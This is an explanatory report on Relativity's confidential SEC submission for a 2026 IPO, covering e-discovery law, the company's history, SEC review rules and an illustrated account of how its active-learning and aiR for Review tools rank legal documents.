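# Relativity's confidential filing for a US stock market listing

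## What did Relativity announce, and what does the company do?

Relativity is a Chicago company whose software helps legal teams search, sort and review large collections of documents, increasingly with artificial intelligence. It has no connection with the rocket maker Relativity Space or the film company Relativity Media. On 19 March 2026, Relativity announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on Form S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a proposed initial public offering (IPO), which would be its first sale of shares to the public. Form S-1 describes a US company's business, finances and risks, along with the terms of its share offering. The SEC reviews these disclosures before the company sells shares to the public.

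In a short, two-paragraph announcement, Relativity said it planned to offer Class A common stock but had not yet decided the number of shares or the price range. The sale was subject to the SEC's review and to "market and other conditions". The rest of the announcement was legal wording under Rule 135, which lets a company give notice of a planned offering without making an offer. Relativity also stressed to the trade site Artificial Lawyer that a confidential submission does not confirm that an IPO will take place (*Relativity Confirms Proposed IPO Registration, But Is This A Good Time?*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the company had not published a Form S-1, set a price or announced a withdrawal.

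### What e-discovery involves

Relativity became known for e-discovery, which means finding, reviewing and handing over electronic documents for a lawsuit or investigation. Discovery is the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. In US federal courts, the main provision is Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the rule, as reproduced in Crushendo's *FRCP 34 Producing documents, electronically stored information, and tangible things*, a party may request documents and electronically stored information in the other side's possession, custody or control, whatever the medium.

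Suppose a former distributor sues a manufacturer for breach of contract and asks for every message about the decision to end the contract. The manufacturer's staff wrote several million emails and chat messages over the years in question, most of them unrelated to the distributor. The manufacturer must first stop anyone from deleting them, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. *Managing Discovery of Electronic Information*, a Federal Judicial Center guide for federal judges, covers these holds and the sanctions for destroying evidence. The manufacturer's lawyers then copy the messages into one place, remove duplicates and look for the ones that bear on the dispute. They must hand over the relevant messages, even those that hurt their client.

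Legal privilege is an exception. If the sales director wrote to the company's lawyer to ask whether the contract could lawfully be ended, the manufacturer can withhold that email. But Rule 26, in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, requires a party that withholds material as privileged to say so expressly and describe what it is withholding. So the lawyers have to make at least two decisions about a message, one on relevance and one on privilege, and record both.

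A party may face sanctions if it fails to produce a relevant email. If it accidentally produces a privileged one, it reveals legal advice to its opponent and may lose the right to keep that advice secret. An earlier edition of the Federal Judicial Center guide attributes much of the cost and delay of exhaustive review before production to fear. Federal Rule of Evidence 502, in force since September 2008, gave courts a common framework for handling accidental disclosures, but parties still have to search for privileged documents.

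Traditionally, a junior lawyer or a paralegal did the reading. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud hosts Relativity's platform, says such staff spent hours combing through evidence by hand to find facts. This stopped being practical because there were too many documents. Suppose one million documents remain after the manufacturer's lawyers have removed the duplicates, and a reviewer gets through 50 an hour. Reading them all once would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time. A judge can limit a request whose burden outweighs its likely benefit, but what remains may still be far too much to read without help.

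The law changed more slowly than the offices it applied to. Well before the rules addressed the problem, Judge Shira Scheindlin and Jeffrey Rabkin pointed out in *Electronic Discovery in Federal Civil Litigation* that a growing share of discoverable information was on computers, and that there had been no widespread debate about whether the existing rules were adequate. Amendments in 2006 recognised electronically stored information by name, as the committee notes in Justia's *Rule 34* explain. Discovery and e-discovery are now nearly the same thing. *Discovery Of Electronic Evidence*, a handbook chapter on antitrust cases, makes no distinction between them because most discovery consists of searching for and producing electronic material.

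Software such as Relativity's covers most of this sequence. KMWorld's *kCura, Andrew Sieja CEO* lists its functions as processing, reviewing, analysing and producing electronic data. The platform takes in many kinds of files, makes their text searchable, shows documents to reviewers, stores each decision and exports the set that goes to the other side. It uses machine learning at the review stage, where, according to Srivastava's (2026) Reuters report on the filing, it prioritises documents likely to be relevant.

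### From kCura to Relativity

Andrew Sieja, a programmer, started the company in Chicago in 2001. A speaker biography in Techweek's *Going Global* (2013) gives the month as February. In *kCura to Relativity*, Sieja recalls first wanting to build a boutique consulting firm for collaboration and knowledge management tools. He called it kCura, from "k" for knowledge and "cura", which he gives as the Latin root for management. He says the domain name was also available.

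Relativity's software began as a consulting job in 2004, when the law firm Foley & Lardner hired kCura to build a system for managing and reviewing case documents. According to Techweek's *An Origin Story*, Sieja took 40% off his price in exchange for the rights to the software. Foley & Lardner's *Cutting-Edge Technology*, a page on the firm's site, confirms that the firm helped develop Relativity but does not mention the terms. If Techweek's account is right, the discount was a very good investment, because kCura could not have sold the system to anyone else without those rights.

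It began doing so in 2007. Sieja writes that legal discovery was going electronic and data volumes were rising steeply, so the company gave up consulting and focused entirely on the one product. The law firm DLA Piper, one of the first new customers, brought in enough business to make that possible, according to Above the Law's *A Conversation With kCura Founder Andrew Sieja* (2017). Sieja funded nearly all of the growth from the company's own revenue and took no outside money until 2015, when the investment firm ICONIQ Capital invested $125 million.

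For Relativity's first decade on the market, customers mostly ran the software on their own servers or paid a hosting provider to run it. Younger rivals such as Everlaw, CS Disco and Logikcull started in the cloud. Everlaw's chief executive, AJ Shankar, said that kCura's large network made it hard to dislodge but also slow to move, because it had committed itself to decisions from before the cloud. Above the Law reported his remark while kCura was moving to the cloud itself. The company had begun piloting a cloud version, RelativityOne, in 2016, and it opened the service to the public in early 2017. RelativityOne let customers keep their data in Microsoft's data centres instead of maintaining their own. Techweek later counted more than 20 firms, including Deloitte, BDO and FTI, that were offering RelativityOne to their own clients.

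In August 2017 kCura renamed itself Relativity, after its product. Users already called the company by that name. According to the press release in Legal IT Professionals' *kCura Rebrands as Relativity*, it had more than 160,000 users in 13,000 organisations, including the US Department of Justice and 199 of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the 200 US law firms with the highest revenue. In April 2026 Relativity had 93 petabytes (93 million gigabytes) of data under management.

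Sieja ran the company until 1 July 2019, when he handed over to Mike Gamson, a former senior vice president at LinkedIn, and became executive chairman, according to LawNext's *E-Discovery Company Relativity Names a New CEO* (2019). Sieja presented the change as his own decision in *A New Leader Joins the Relativity Team*. In November 2022 Relativity named Phil Saunders to succeed Gamson as chief executive from 12 December, and he still holds the post. Saunders had run Saba Software and Cornerstone OnDemand, which both sell software for managing staff and training, and had sat on Cornerstone's board while its shares traded publicly.

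The finance chief, Kirk Larsen, brought more direct experience of going public. He joined in 2024 from Black Knight, a supplier of software and data for housing finance, and Relativity credited him with a pivotal role in Black Knight's IPO. The two appointments mean that Relativity's top managers know what a listing requires, but they are weak evidence of how long the company had been planning one, because a private company may want such people for many reasons.

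After the March announcement, Relativity bought Gavel in June 2026, whose technology brings Relativity into Microsoft Word. In July it promoted its chief product officer, Chris Brown, to president. On 16 September, according to Relativity's *Newsroom*, the company renamed its cloud platform from RelativityOne to Relativity aiR. The new name can confuse readers of older material, where "aiR" refers only to the AI tools inside the platform, such as aiR for Review.

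### The new label of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, ten days before it announced the filing, Relativity presented a new visual identity at Legalweek, an industry conference in New York. It also set out its move from e-discovery to "legal data intelligence", a term that covers litigation as well as investigations, regulatory inquiries, contract reviews, privacy matters and public records requests. Saunders said that e-discovery remained at the core and that the new brand did not change the company's foundation.

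The phrase is marketing, but the tasks it groups together are similar. When hackers copy a company's files, the company has to work out whose health records or identity numbers were in them so it can notify those people. When someone demands to see the personal data an organisation holds on them, its staff must find that data. Neither case need involve a lawsuit, but both involve much the same steps as the manufacturer's search for messages about its distributor: gathering a large, messy collection, finding the few items that matter, and keeping a record that will hold up if questioned later. By Relativity's own count, such non-litigation work already accounts for more than half of the data arriving on its platform.

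Relativity gave a fuller explanation on its blog, including of the logo. The boxes in the old logo stood for documents, from the days when people scanned in paper pages, and the designers incorporated them into the letter R. Relativity also traces the vocabulary to the Legal Data Intelligence project, which a group of industry figures started in 2022 and in which Relativity participates.

Relativity has not linked the rebranding to the filing, and the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, who recounted the rebranding in his report on the filing, did not claim that one led to the other. A company about to ask the public for money has an obvious interest in showing that it serves a wider market than lawsuits, and a Form S-1 has to describe the business and its markets in detail. But the company's vocabulary changed gradually. When Saunders was appointed in 2022, it called itself a legal and compliance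 technology company. In October 2025, when Relativity (2025) presented its plans for the platform, Brown was already talking about "legal data intelligence tasks", and by January 2026 Relativity was using the new label for the company as a whole. The rebranding in March made that label official. This gradual change is equally consistent with a company preparing for investors and with one whose customers had found other uses for its software.

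### Why companies and their investors want an IPO

Before a company goes public, only a limited group holds its shares, typically founders, employees and investment firms. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* defines an IPO as the first time a company offers its shares to the general public. The company usually applies at the same time to list the shares on an exchange such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, where anyone can then trade them.

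Most large IPOs consist only of new shares, and the money from selling those goes to the company. According to the SEC, a public company can also use its own stock to pay for acquisitions and attract staff, may find it easier to raise money again, and gains some prestige. Relativity has not said what it would do with the proceeds. Artificial Lawyer guessed, plausibly, that it would expand further beyond e-discovery and perhaps buy rivals or companies in new fields.

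An IPO gives early investors a way to turn their shares into cash. Those shares may be worth a great deal on paper but have few buyers. In 2022 Relativity named Sieja, ICONIQ and the private equity firm Silver Lake as equity partners with seats on its board. Holders like these can sell some shares in the offering itself, in which case the proceeds from those shares go to them rather than to the company. Or they can wait and sell on the exchange, usually after a lock-up period, typically 180 days, during which they have agreed not to sell. Relativity did not say in its March announcement whether any existing owner plans to sell.

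The announcement's reference to "Class A" stock suggests that Relativity will have more than one class of common stock. Some companies issue two classes and sell the public the one with fewer votes, so that a founder or another large holder can keep control without owning most of the shares. Relativity has not disclosed how many votes each class would carry.

Going public takes fees and months of work, and it gives managers permanent reporting duties that they are legally liable for meeting. Some decisions will also need the approval of public shareholders. The company must publish its financial statements and details of its material contracts, customers and suppliers, which competitors can then read. A confidential submission lets it delay that disclosure while SEC staff read the draft.

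## What does a confidential filing involve, and how far has this one got?

As far as outsiders can tell, Relativity has taken only the first step towards a listing. In March it submitted a draft registration statement, which the SEC does not call a filing. A company files the registration statement later. According to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of staff answers to common questions, a draft needs no signatures, auditors' consent or fee. These are due when the company files publicly. The company's lawyers send the draft through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, under a code that keeps it out of public view.

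Congress created this confidential route in the JOBS Act of 2012 for "emerging growth companies", newer businesses with yearly revenue below a limit that is now $1.235 billion. In 2017, SEC staff opened confidential review to every company planning an IPO, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025). Relativity has not said whether it is an emerging growth company, but the waiting period before the road show is the same either way.

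The staff widened the policy again in March 2025, mostly for companies that already have public shares. These companies may now use confidential review for a later offering, however long ago they listed. Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025) describes a change that also helps companies listing for the first time. The first draft may leave out the names of the underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company and sell them to investors, so a company can start the review before it has chosen its banks. The process for IPOs otherwise changed little, according to JD Supra's *SEC expands confidential review of registration statements*. Dunshee's *Draft Registration Statements* (2026) describes the staff's extension of confidential review in September 2026 to bonds backed by pools of loans, which does not affect Relativity.

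### From the draft to the public filing

Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read the draft to see whether it gives investors the information the rules require. They do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. They usually send their first letter, a list of numbered comments, about four weeks after the submission. They might ask a software company how it counts customers, or what evidence supports its claim to lead the market. The company answers each comment in writing and submits an amended draft, which the staff also read. This can go on for several rounds. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), the staff will also consider reasonable requests for a faster review.

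The draft has to be substantially complete, but a company may leave out financial information that it reasonably believes the rules will no longer require when it files publicly. For example, a company that submits a draft in November 2026 and expects to file publicly in April 2027 can omit its results for the nine months to September 2026, because the audited results for the whole of 2026 will have replaced them by April.

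Once the staff have few questions left, the company can file its Form S-1 publicly. It must publish the original draft and every amended draft at the same time, so readers can trace what changed during the review. The first public version must be complete, with signed audit reports and exhibits. It also exposes the company and its underwriters to liability for material misstatements under Section 11 of the Securities Act. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026) explains that this liability is stricter than under the Exchange Act, the other main law under which companies register shares.

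The company must wait at least 15 days after the public filing before starting its road show, the series of meetings at which managers present the company to investors. If there is no road show, at least 15 days must pass between the public filing and the registration taking effect. Congress originally set the period at 21 days for emerging growth companies and shortened it in 2015.

That wait may shrink again, as panellists at an SEC roundtable in July 2026 suggested reducing or abolishing it, according to Lynn (2026), in *SEC Holds Roundtable on Modernizing IPOs and Expanding Access to Public Markets*. The panellists came from law firms, an investment bank, the New York Stock Exchange and the trading venue OTC Markets. All of these earn money when companies list or shares trade, so their agreement is weak evidence of what investors would accept.

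### What a company may say before it files

Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering its shares before it files a registration statement. A draft does not count as a filing, so the ban still applied to Relativity after 19 March. "Offer" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech, so an interview in which the chief executive talked up the company's prospects could count as one if it stirred investors' interest in the shares. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". The ban is meant to make investors judge a company by a document for which it is legally liable, rather than by its publicity.

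Relativity announced its filing under Rule 135, a narrow exception. A notice under the rule may give the company's name, the type and amount of the securities, the expected timing and, briefly, the manner and purpose of the sale. Relativity left out the amount, timing and purpose. The rule doesn't allow a notice to name the underwriters, which is why the names of Relativity's banks reached the public through the press. Bloomberg Law's *Silver Lake-Backed Relativity Confidentially Files for US IPO* (2026) listed Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among them. Hoodline's *Relativity Files Confidentially For IPO, Eyes $750M Raise* (2026) gave a secondhand figure for the possible size of the offering.

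Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and companies in confidential review normally ask the SEC to treat their drafts as exempt. The SEC warns that a public statement about the offering may affect whether it can withhold the draft, so even a notice this short carries a risk.

A company may also sound out large investors in private before or after it files, which lawyers call "testing the waters". The JOBS Act first allowed this for emerging growth companies, as part of a wider loosening that Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* describes. In 2019 the SEC adopted Rule 163B, which separately gives every company the same freedom. SEC staff still correctly state in their answers that other companies cannot rely on that part of the Act, but those companies can use Rule 163B instead.

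The investors at such meetings must be institutions of a certain size or sophistication. Under this rule, Relativity could show a pension fund its results, ask what valuation the fund would consider fair, and learn whether there was enough demand before publishing any figures, but it could not take orders. Relativity has not said whether it has held any such meetings, and it does not have to.

These rules may also change. Ervine (2026) reports in *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization* that in May 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, called the rules a "spider web" and asked the staff to recommend reforms. Atkins pointed out that the last major revision was more than 20 years old. The SEC asked for comments by 27 July, an early step in making a rule.

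### Road show, price and first day of trading

Just before the road show, the company amends its Form S-1 to add the number of shares and a price range, which must be a good-faith estimate. During the road show, which typically lasts a week or two, the chief executive and the finance chief present the company to fund managers, in person or by video, and answer questions. The underwriters then collect orders and note how many shares each fund would buy at each price.

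Suppose a company offers 30 million shares at $20 to $22 each. At the midpoint it would raise $630 million. If funds ask for far more than 30 million shares at $22, the company can increase the price range. If few will pay more than $20, it can sell at $20 and raise $600 million, cut the price further or call off the sale. The clothing company Reformation had to price its shares at the bottom of its range in July 2026. It raised $210.9 million and then began trading, according to Law360's *Permira-Backed Reformation Prices $210.9M IPO*.

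The company cannot complete any sale until its registration statement becomes "effective". Under Section 8(a) of the Securities Act, this happens automatically 20 days after filing, as Ropes & Gray's *SEC Staff Updates Its Guidance* (2025) explains. Most companies do not want that, because they cannot know 20 days ahead what investors will pay. They add a sentence, known as a delaying amendment, that prevents the statement from taking effect automatically, and later ask the SEC to declare it effective on the day they want to set the price.

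The automatic route became useful during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when the SEC had too few staff working to process such requests. The SEC let companies remove the delaying amendment and go ahead after 20 days without a final price in the document. Dunshee (2026) reported for the law firm Cooley that SEC staff issued much the same guidance before another shutdown began at the end of January 2026.

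The last steps before trading normally take less than a day. The SEC declares the registration statement effective in the afternoon, the company and its underwriters agree on a price after the market closes, and the shares start trading the next morning. Buyers pay for their shares a day or two later.

### A worked timetable

The table below follows an imaginary company that files publicly on the first Monday of 2027 and holds seven working days of investor meetings. The public holidays on 18 January and 15 February are not counted as working days.

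| Date | Step | What determines the date |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January 2027 | The company files its Form S-1 publicly, with all earlier drafts | The company's choice, once SEC staff have few comments left |
| Tuesday 19 January | The road show opens and the company publishes its price range | The 15-day wait after the public filing |
| Wednesday 27 January | The road show ends, the registration becomes effective and the company sets its price | The assumed length of the road show |
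| Thursday 28 January | The shares begin trading | The morning after pricing |
| Thursday 25 February or later | The SEC releases its comment letters and the company's replies | At least 20 business days after effectiveness |

The shares start trading 24 days after the public filing. The rules set no minimum length for a road show, so a company that skipped it could ask for its registration to take effect on 19 January and start trading the next morning. However, a company selling hundreds of millions of dollars of stock to investors who have never owned it is unlikely to skip the road show.

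If Relativity filed publicly on Monday 7 December 2026, its road show could open on Tuesday 22 December. The company could therefore lawfully list before the end of the year, but fund managers are hard to reach over Christmas, so January or later is far more realistic.

### Why the accounts go stale

The timetable also depends on the age of the company's accounts. Current SEC rules require the latest balance sheet to be less than 135 days old when the registration becomes effective. Once 45 days have passed since the end of its financial year, a company listing for the first time must also include audited accounts for that year.

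If Relativity's financial year is the calendar year, the draft it submitted in March 2026 would have contained results up to the end of 2025, which it could have used until about the middle of May. It could have used results to the end of March until about 12 August, and results to the end of June until about 11 November. A public filing in December 2026 would need figures to the end of September. The document investors read will therefore differ from the March draft, even if SEC staff asked for no changes.

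The deadlines mean companies can list only during certain periods. The imaginary company in the table can use its September figures because it prices its shares before the middle of February. If it had filed three weeks later, on 25 January, its road show could not have opened until 9 February. Seven working days of meetings would have taken it to 18 February, past the deadline, and it would have had to wait for its auditors to finish the 2026 accounts.

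In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing these day counts. Under the proposal, a company would generally have to include any interim results that it had filed, or should have filed, by the date of its registration statement (Dunshee, 2026). The same set of proposals would let public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, and would give newly listed companies at least five years before the fullest disclosure duties applied. The comment periods had closed by 1 September, but the SEC had not yet issued final rules, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). If the SEC adopted the proposals before Relativity listed, investors would get less information from the company in its first years on the market than under the current rules.

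### Who gains from confidentiality

The main benefit to a company is that it can abandon the offering privately. If it withdraws before the public filing, its drafts and correspondence with the SEC can stay confidential, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*. The law firm considers this especially useful when markets are volatile or when a company is weighing other ways to raise money. Smith Anderson's *SEC to Review Draft Registration Statements on a Nonpublic Basis* adds that a company can sometimes withdraw without the stigma of press coverage about a failed offering.

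Law360's *Oura Cites Market 'Uncertainty' In Delaying Estimated $2B IPO* reports that Oura, which makes fitness-tracking rings, postponed its IPO in September 2026, a week after telling regulators that it hoped to raise $2.1 billion. The company blamed uncertainty in the market. By then anyone could read its figures and its target, which a company that pulls back during confidential review doesn't have to make public.

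Relativity has kept only part of this protection. Because it announced its submission, lawyers and investors know that it was considering an IPO and will notice if none follows. The company has not explained the announcement. It may have wanted to get ahead of a leak, reassure staff who hold shares, or let potential buyers of the whole company know that it had another option. Its figures, which probably matter more, remain confidential. Everlaw and CS Disco would learn a lot from Relativity's profit margins, its dependence on particular customers and the share of its revenue that comes from AI, but they may never see this information if the offering doesn't go ahead.

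Filing confidentially puts investors at a disadvantage because they get less time to study the numbers. If Relativity had filed publicly in March, analysts would have had more than eight months to study its accounts and watch how it answered the SEC's questions. Under the confidential route, they may get little more than three weeks. The company must still publish all its drafts, but investors then get the information all at once, in a document that often runs to several hundred pages. A large fund can put a team of analysts on it for the 15 days, but an individual investor with a job probably can't do the same.

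Testing the waters widens this gap, since the institutions may have met the managers months earlier. Another weakness is that investors who buy in the IPO must decide without seeing the SEC's letters, which show which claims the staff doubted and how the company defended them. In the worked example, the letters appear four weeks after trading begins.

One reasonable reply to these objections is that, without confidentiality, some companies would put off an IPO or sell themselves privately, and public investors would then see no accounts at all. This supports private review of early drafts, but it is a much weaker justification for a wait as short as 15 days, because by then the company has already decided to publish. A longer wait would still let a company withdraw quietly before publishing, although it would expose the company to market swings for longer between publishing its figures and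 selling its shares.

Public records don't show what share of confidential submissions end in a listing. Companies that list eventually publish their drafts, but many of the others leave no public record of having submitted one. Counting only companies that, like Relativity, announced their submissions would probably overstate the success rate, because companies that seriously doubt they will list have good reason to keep quiet.

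### Where Relativity's offering stands

In March, Relativity told Artificial Lawyer that an IPO might not follow, and it has published nothing since then that makes the plan more definite. Between 25 August and 7 October 2026, its newsroom carried 20 items on products, partnerships, awards and its annual conference, and none on the offering. As of 6 December, there was no known public filing or withdrawal.

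The company's silence about the sale is weak evidence of whether it will go ahead. The gun-jumping rules discourage it from discussing the sale, while Rule 169 protects the ordinary business news that a private company regularly gives its customers. Its newsroom would therefore likely be full of product announcements whether it was about to file or had shelved the idea.

The SEC's first comments are due after about four weeks and later rounds are usually quicker, so a review that began in March could well have ended by the summer. Slow work at the SEC is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of more than eight months, though a difficult accounting question could have prolonged the review. More likely, Relativity or its owners chose to wait. Goswami (2026) reported in September, in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, that other companies were putting off their listings.

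If the offering goes ahead, the first firm sign will be a Form S-1 under Relativity's name on EDGAR, which anyone can search for free. There might be no public record if Relativity abandons the plan.

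## How does Relativity's AI review documents?

Relativity's platform offers two main AI methods for finding the relevant documents in a large collection. In active learning, a classifier learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks the documents they have not yet read. In aiR for Review, lawyers describe what they are looking for, and a large language model compares each document with that description. Both rely mostly on text that the software has already extracted, so a mistake made before the review starts can cause either method to miss a document.

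### From mailbox to production

In the lawsuit over the ended distribution contract, the manufacturer first has to collect its messages. Relativity's software can copy data directly from some of the systems that store it. In September 2026, Relativity announced a faster link to archives run by Smarsh, which stores companies' communications. The software can also collect employees' conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and, since May 2026, Claude (Relativity, 2026).

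The software then separates emails from their attachments. Under the processing standards of EDRM, an e-discovery industry group, an attachment becomes a separate file with its own number and a link back to its email. Next, the software extracts the text. A scanned letter is an image, so someone has to run optical character recognition (OCR) to convert its words into text before any text-based tool can read it.

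To remove duplicates, the software computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from each file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one letter changes the hash. The platform computes separate hashes for an email's body, header, recipients and attachments, according to Relativity's *Deduplication considerations*. If the sales director wrote to nine colleagues, the same message may be in ten mailboxes, but the lawyers need to read it only once.

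Relativity's software misses some duplicate emails. The email hashes are case-sensitive, and Relativity warns that the same address gives different results with and without capital letters. Moving old mail into an archive can also slightly change the formatting of the headers, after which the software no longer recognises the copies as duplicates. The remaining copies cost money to review and create a risk that one lawyer withholds a message as privileged while another hands over a duplicate.

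The remaining documents are reviewed for relevance and then for privilege. Finally, the lawyers export the set for the other side. This set, known as the production, usually has numbered pages and any protected passages blacked out. The distributor's lawyers can load it into their own review platform and search it for evidence.

### Active learning

Active learning is the older of the two methods. Since 2023 Relativity has offered it in a part of the platform called Review Center. It works in a cycle:

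1. Lawyers read some documents and code each one as relevant or not relevant.
2. The software trains a classifier on those decisions, looking for patterns in the text that separate the two groups.
3. The classifier scores every document that the lawyers have not coded.
4. The software sends lawyers the documents with the highest scores, along with some that it is unsure about.
5. Their new decisions go back into the classifier, the scores change, and the cycle repeats.

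In the current version, Relativity updates the rankings each time the document queue refreshes. In an older version, according to Relativity's manual *Running Prioritized Review*, about 140 of every 200 documents in the queue were the highest-ranking ones left, 40 had scores between 40 and 60, and 20 were chosen at random.

The high-ranking documents show lawyers the likely evidence early. Coding a document with a middling score improves the classifier more, because the decision could have gone either way. The random documents give lawyers a chance to find a kind of evidence that the classifier would rank low because nobody has coded it yet.

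After enough cycles, the lawyers see fewer and fewer relevant documents and can consider stopping. But the classifier may have missed a whole group of relevant documents that use unfamiliar vocabulary, so the lawyers usually check a random sample of the unread documents first.

The method depends heavily on the people who code the documents. If one reviewer marks every message about delivery delays as relevant and another marks none, the classifier learns from contradictory examples. Relativity says the classifier can handle occasional inconsistencies but works best when a team agrees on what counts as relevant. It also needs new coding decisions for each dispute, because a message that is relevant in a contract case may be irrelevant in a patent case.

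### aiR for Review

Lawyers using aiR for Review write instructions, which Relativity calls prompt criteria. These instructions summarise the dispute, list the important people and organisations, define jargon and code names, and set out what makes a document relevant or irrelevant. They can be up to 15,000 characters long in total, but Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria* recommends only five to ten sentences for the relevance criteria. Lawyers can also upload up to ten documents, such as the complaint, and have the software write a first draft of the instructions.

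The manual advises lawyers to summarise the other side's request for documents rather than paste it in, because such requests are often too long and complex to give good results. This is sensible advice for getting good answers from a language model, but it means the search follows the lawyers' paraphrase of what the distributor asked for. If they leave out a category by mistake, the tool won't look for it in any document.

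The software sends the model the instructions and the text of one document, receives the result, and moves on to the next. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the model assesses each document independently and does not learn from earlier ones. The tool therefore reviews the thousandth email the same way as the first, without a human reviewer's fatigue or shifting standards. But it cannot detect when two emails that look harmless separately are important together.

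For each document, the tool returns a prediction and a score. A 4 means highly relevant, 3 relevant, 2 borderline, 1 not relevant, and 0 highly irrelevant or without useful information. It also returns a written rationale, a counterargument that Relativity calls the "consideration", and up to five quoted passages. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* explains that a score of −1 means the analysis failed. A lawyer who discarded everything below 2 would therefore throw out documents that the tool had never assessed.

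One cause of such failures is a safeguard against invented quotations. The software compares every quoted passage with the text sent to the model. If it cannot find the passage in the document, it replaces the score with −1. If a second attempt also fails, a person should read the document. Relativity says that invented quotations are extremely rare and that spreadsheets and forms tend to set off false alarms. The check does not establish whether the model interpreted a quotation correctly.

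Scores can also change when lawyers run the same instructions on the same document twice. Relativity says the change is usually between neighbouring scores, such as from 1 to 2, and that a drop from 4 to 1 is rare. Even a small change matters if it crosses the lawyers' cutoff. If they plan to produce every document that scores 2 or more, the other side would not see one that drops from 2 to 1.

The tool stores its predictions separately from the human coding, so that lawyers can compare the two. Once they trust the predictions, they can copy them into the human coding in bulk, which may mean that no one ever reads many of the documents.

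The main attraction of aiR Review is its speed. Relativity's *Creating an aiR Review project* gives an average of 10,000 to 13,000 documents an hour for a single job. At that rate, the manufacturer's one million documents would take between 77 and 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for a human reviewer. The lawyers would have to split the documents into at least four jobs, because each can hold at most 300,000. They would also need time to test the instructions and check the results.

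### Testing the instructions

Relativity recommends starting with 50 test documents that people have already coded, some as relevant and some as not. The lawyers run their instructions on these and check every document the tool coded differently. If the tool missed an email because of an acronym, they define the acronym. If it marked every sales report as relevant, they explain which reports do not count. They repeat this on the same 50 documents until the results reasonably match the human decisions.

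The lawyers then test the instructions on a fresh sample of 50 documents, because a good match on the earlier ones may only mean that they tailored the instructions to those documents. Before starting the full run, they validate the instructions on a somewhat larger set by comparing the results with senior reviewers' decisions.

The lawyers have to choose the first 50 documents deliberately. If 3% of the manufacturer's documents are relevant, a random sample of 50 would contain only one or two relevant ones, too few to show what the tool misses. The lawyers can use 50 documents to improve the instructions, but that is too few to measure accuracy across a million.

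In a worked example on Relativity's blog, a practitioner says that revising the instructions took 11.5 hours. The practitioner's tool scored each document separately on about ten legal issues. One issue returned no documents and another returned far too many, which showed which instructions needed work. In ordinary reviews, the practitioner says, teams revise their guidelines over the first two to four weeks.

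When the tool and the human coding disagree, the human may be wrong. A lawyer Relativity interviewed said the counterarguments had changed her mind about whether a document was responsive, meaning covered by the other side's request. Relativity chose to publish that remark, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it suggests that written reasons have a practical benefit over a bare score, because a lawyer can dispute them.

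### One email, two methods

Call the manufacturer Holt and the distributor Calder, and suppose that Holt's sales director sent a colleague this email:

> Bluebird is finished after the spring order. Keep it quiet until Ana signs the replacement.

"Bluebird" was the sales team's private name for Calder. The email is strong evidence that Holt had decided to drop its distributor and wanted to hide the decision, but a search for "Calder" or "contract" would not find the email.

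Active learning requires Holt's lawyers to have already coded other documents. A simple text classifier gives each word or phrase a weight, adds the weights to a starting value to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Relativity's own classifier may be more elaborate, but the principle is the same. Suppose the starting value is −1.5, "replacement" adds 0.6 and "spring order" adds 0.7. Nobody has yet coded a message containing "Bluebird", so that word adds nothing. The total is −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45, or a score of 45.

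Under the older mix of documents, this middling score could be enough to send the email to a lawyer. Suppose the lawyers then code several other messages about Bluebird as relevant, and the word gains a weight of 2.2. If the other weights stay the same, the total rises to 2.0 and the score to 88, so the email moves towards the front of the queue. The lawyers see only the score, so they have to read the email to find out why it matters.

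aiR for Review needs no coded examples to produce a result, but it does need the right facts. On the first run the lawyers have not explained the code name, and the model might give the email a 1, on the grounds that it concerns some unrelated project. If the email is in the test sample, a lawyer who knows the team's slang will spot the mistake and add one line to the instructions: "Bluebird is an internal name for Calder." The second run might then return this:

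| Part of the result | Invented output for the email |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Relevant |
| Score | 4, highly relevant |
| Rationale | The sender expects Holt's dealings with Calder to end after one more order and wants to conceal this until a replacement is in place. |
| Consideration | "Finished" could mean that a delivery schedule is complete, not that the contract is ending. |
| Citation | "Bluebird is finished after the spring order." |

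Active learning may have an advantage if nobody on the legal team has heard of Bluebird, because one document about it among the random ones can lead the classifier to the rest. But if this is the only email that uses the name, the classifier has no others to learn from, and a language model with good instructions is more likely to recognise its meaning. Relativity lets lawyers combine the classifier's queue with aiR for Review.

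Even with careful instructions, aiR for Review can miss an email that is relevant only because of its attachment. Suppose another email reads only "Please sign this today" and has Calder's termination letter attached. A human reviewer would see both and mark the email as relevant. aiR for Review works on the email's own text, so Relativity warns that the tool cannot match a person's decision based on an attachment. The letter has its own text and may well get a high score, so lawyers need to check the email that came with it.

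### Which models it uses, and what happens to client data

These tools run on OpenAI's large language models, which Relativity uses through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Relativity's documentation listed five models in late September 2026. The newest were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, and the others were GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, which Relativity was already using by July 2024. The choice of model depends on the task and on which models are available, and the list does not show which model each tool uses.

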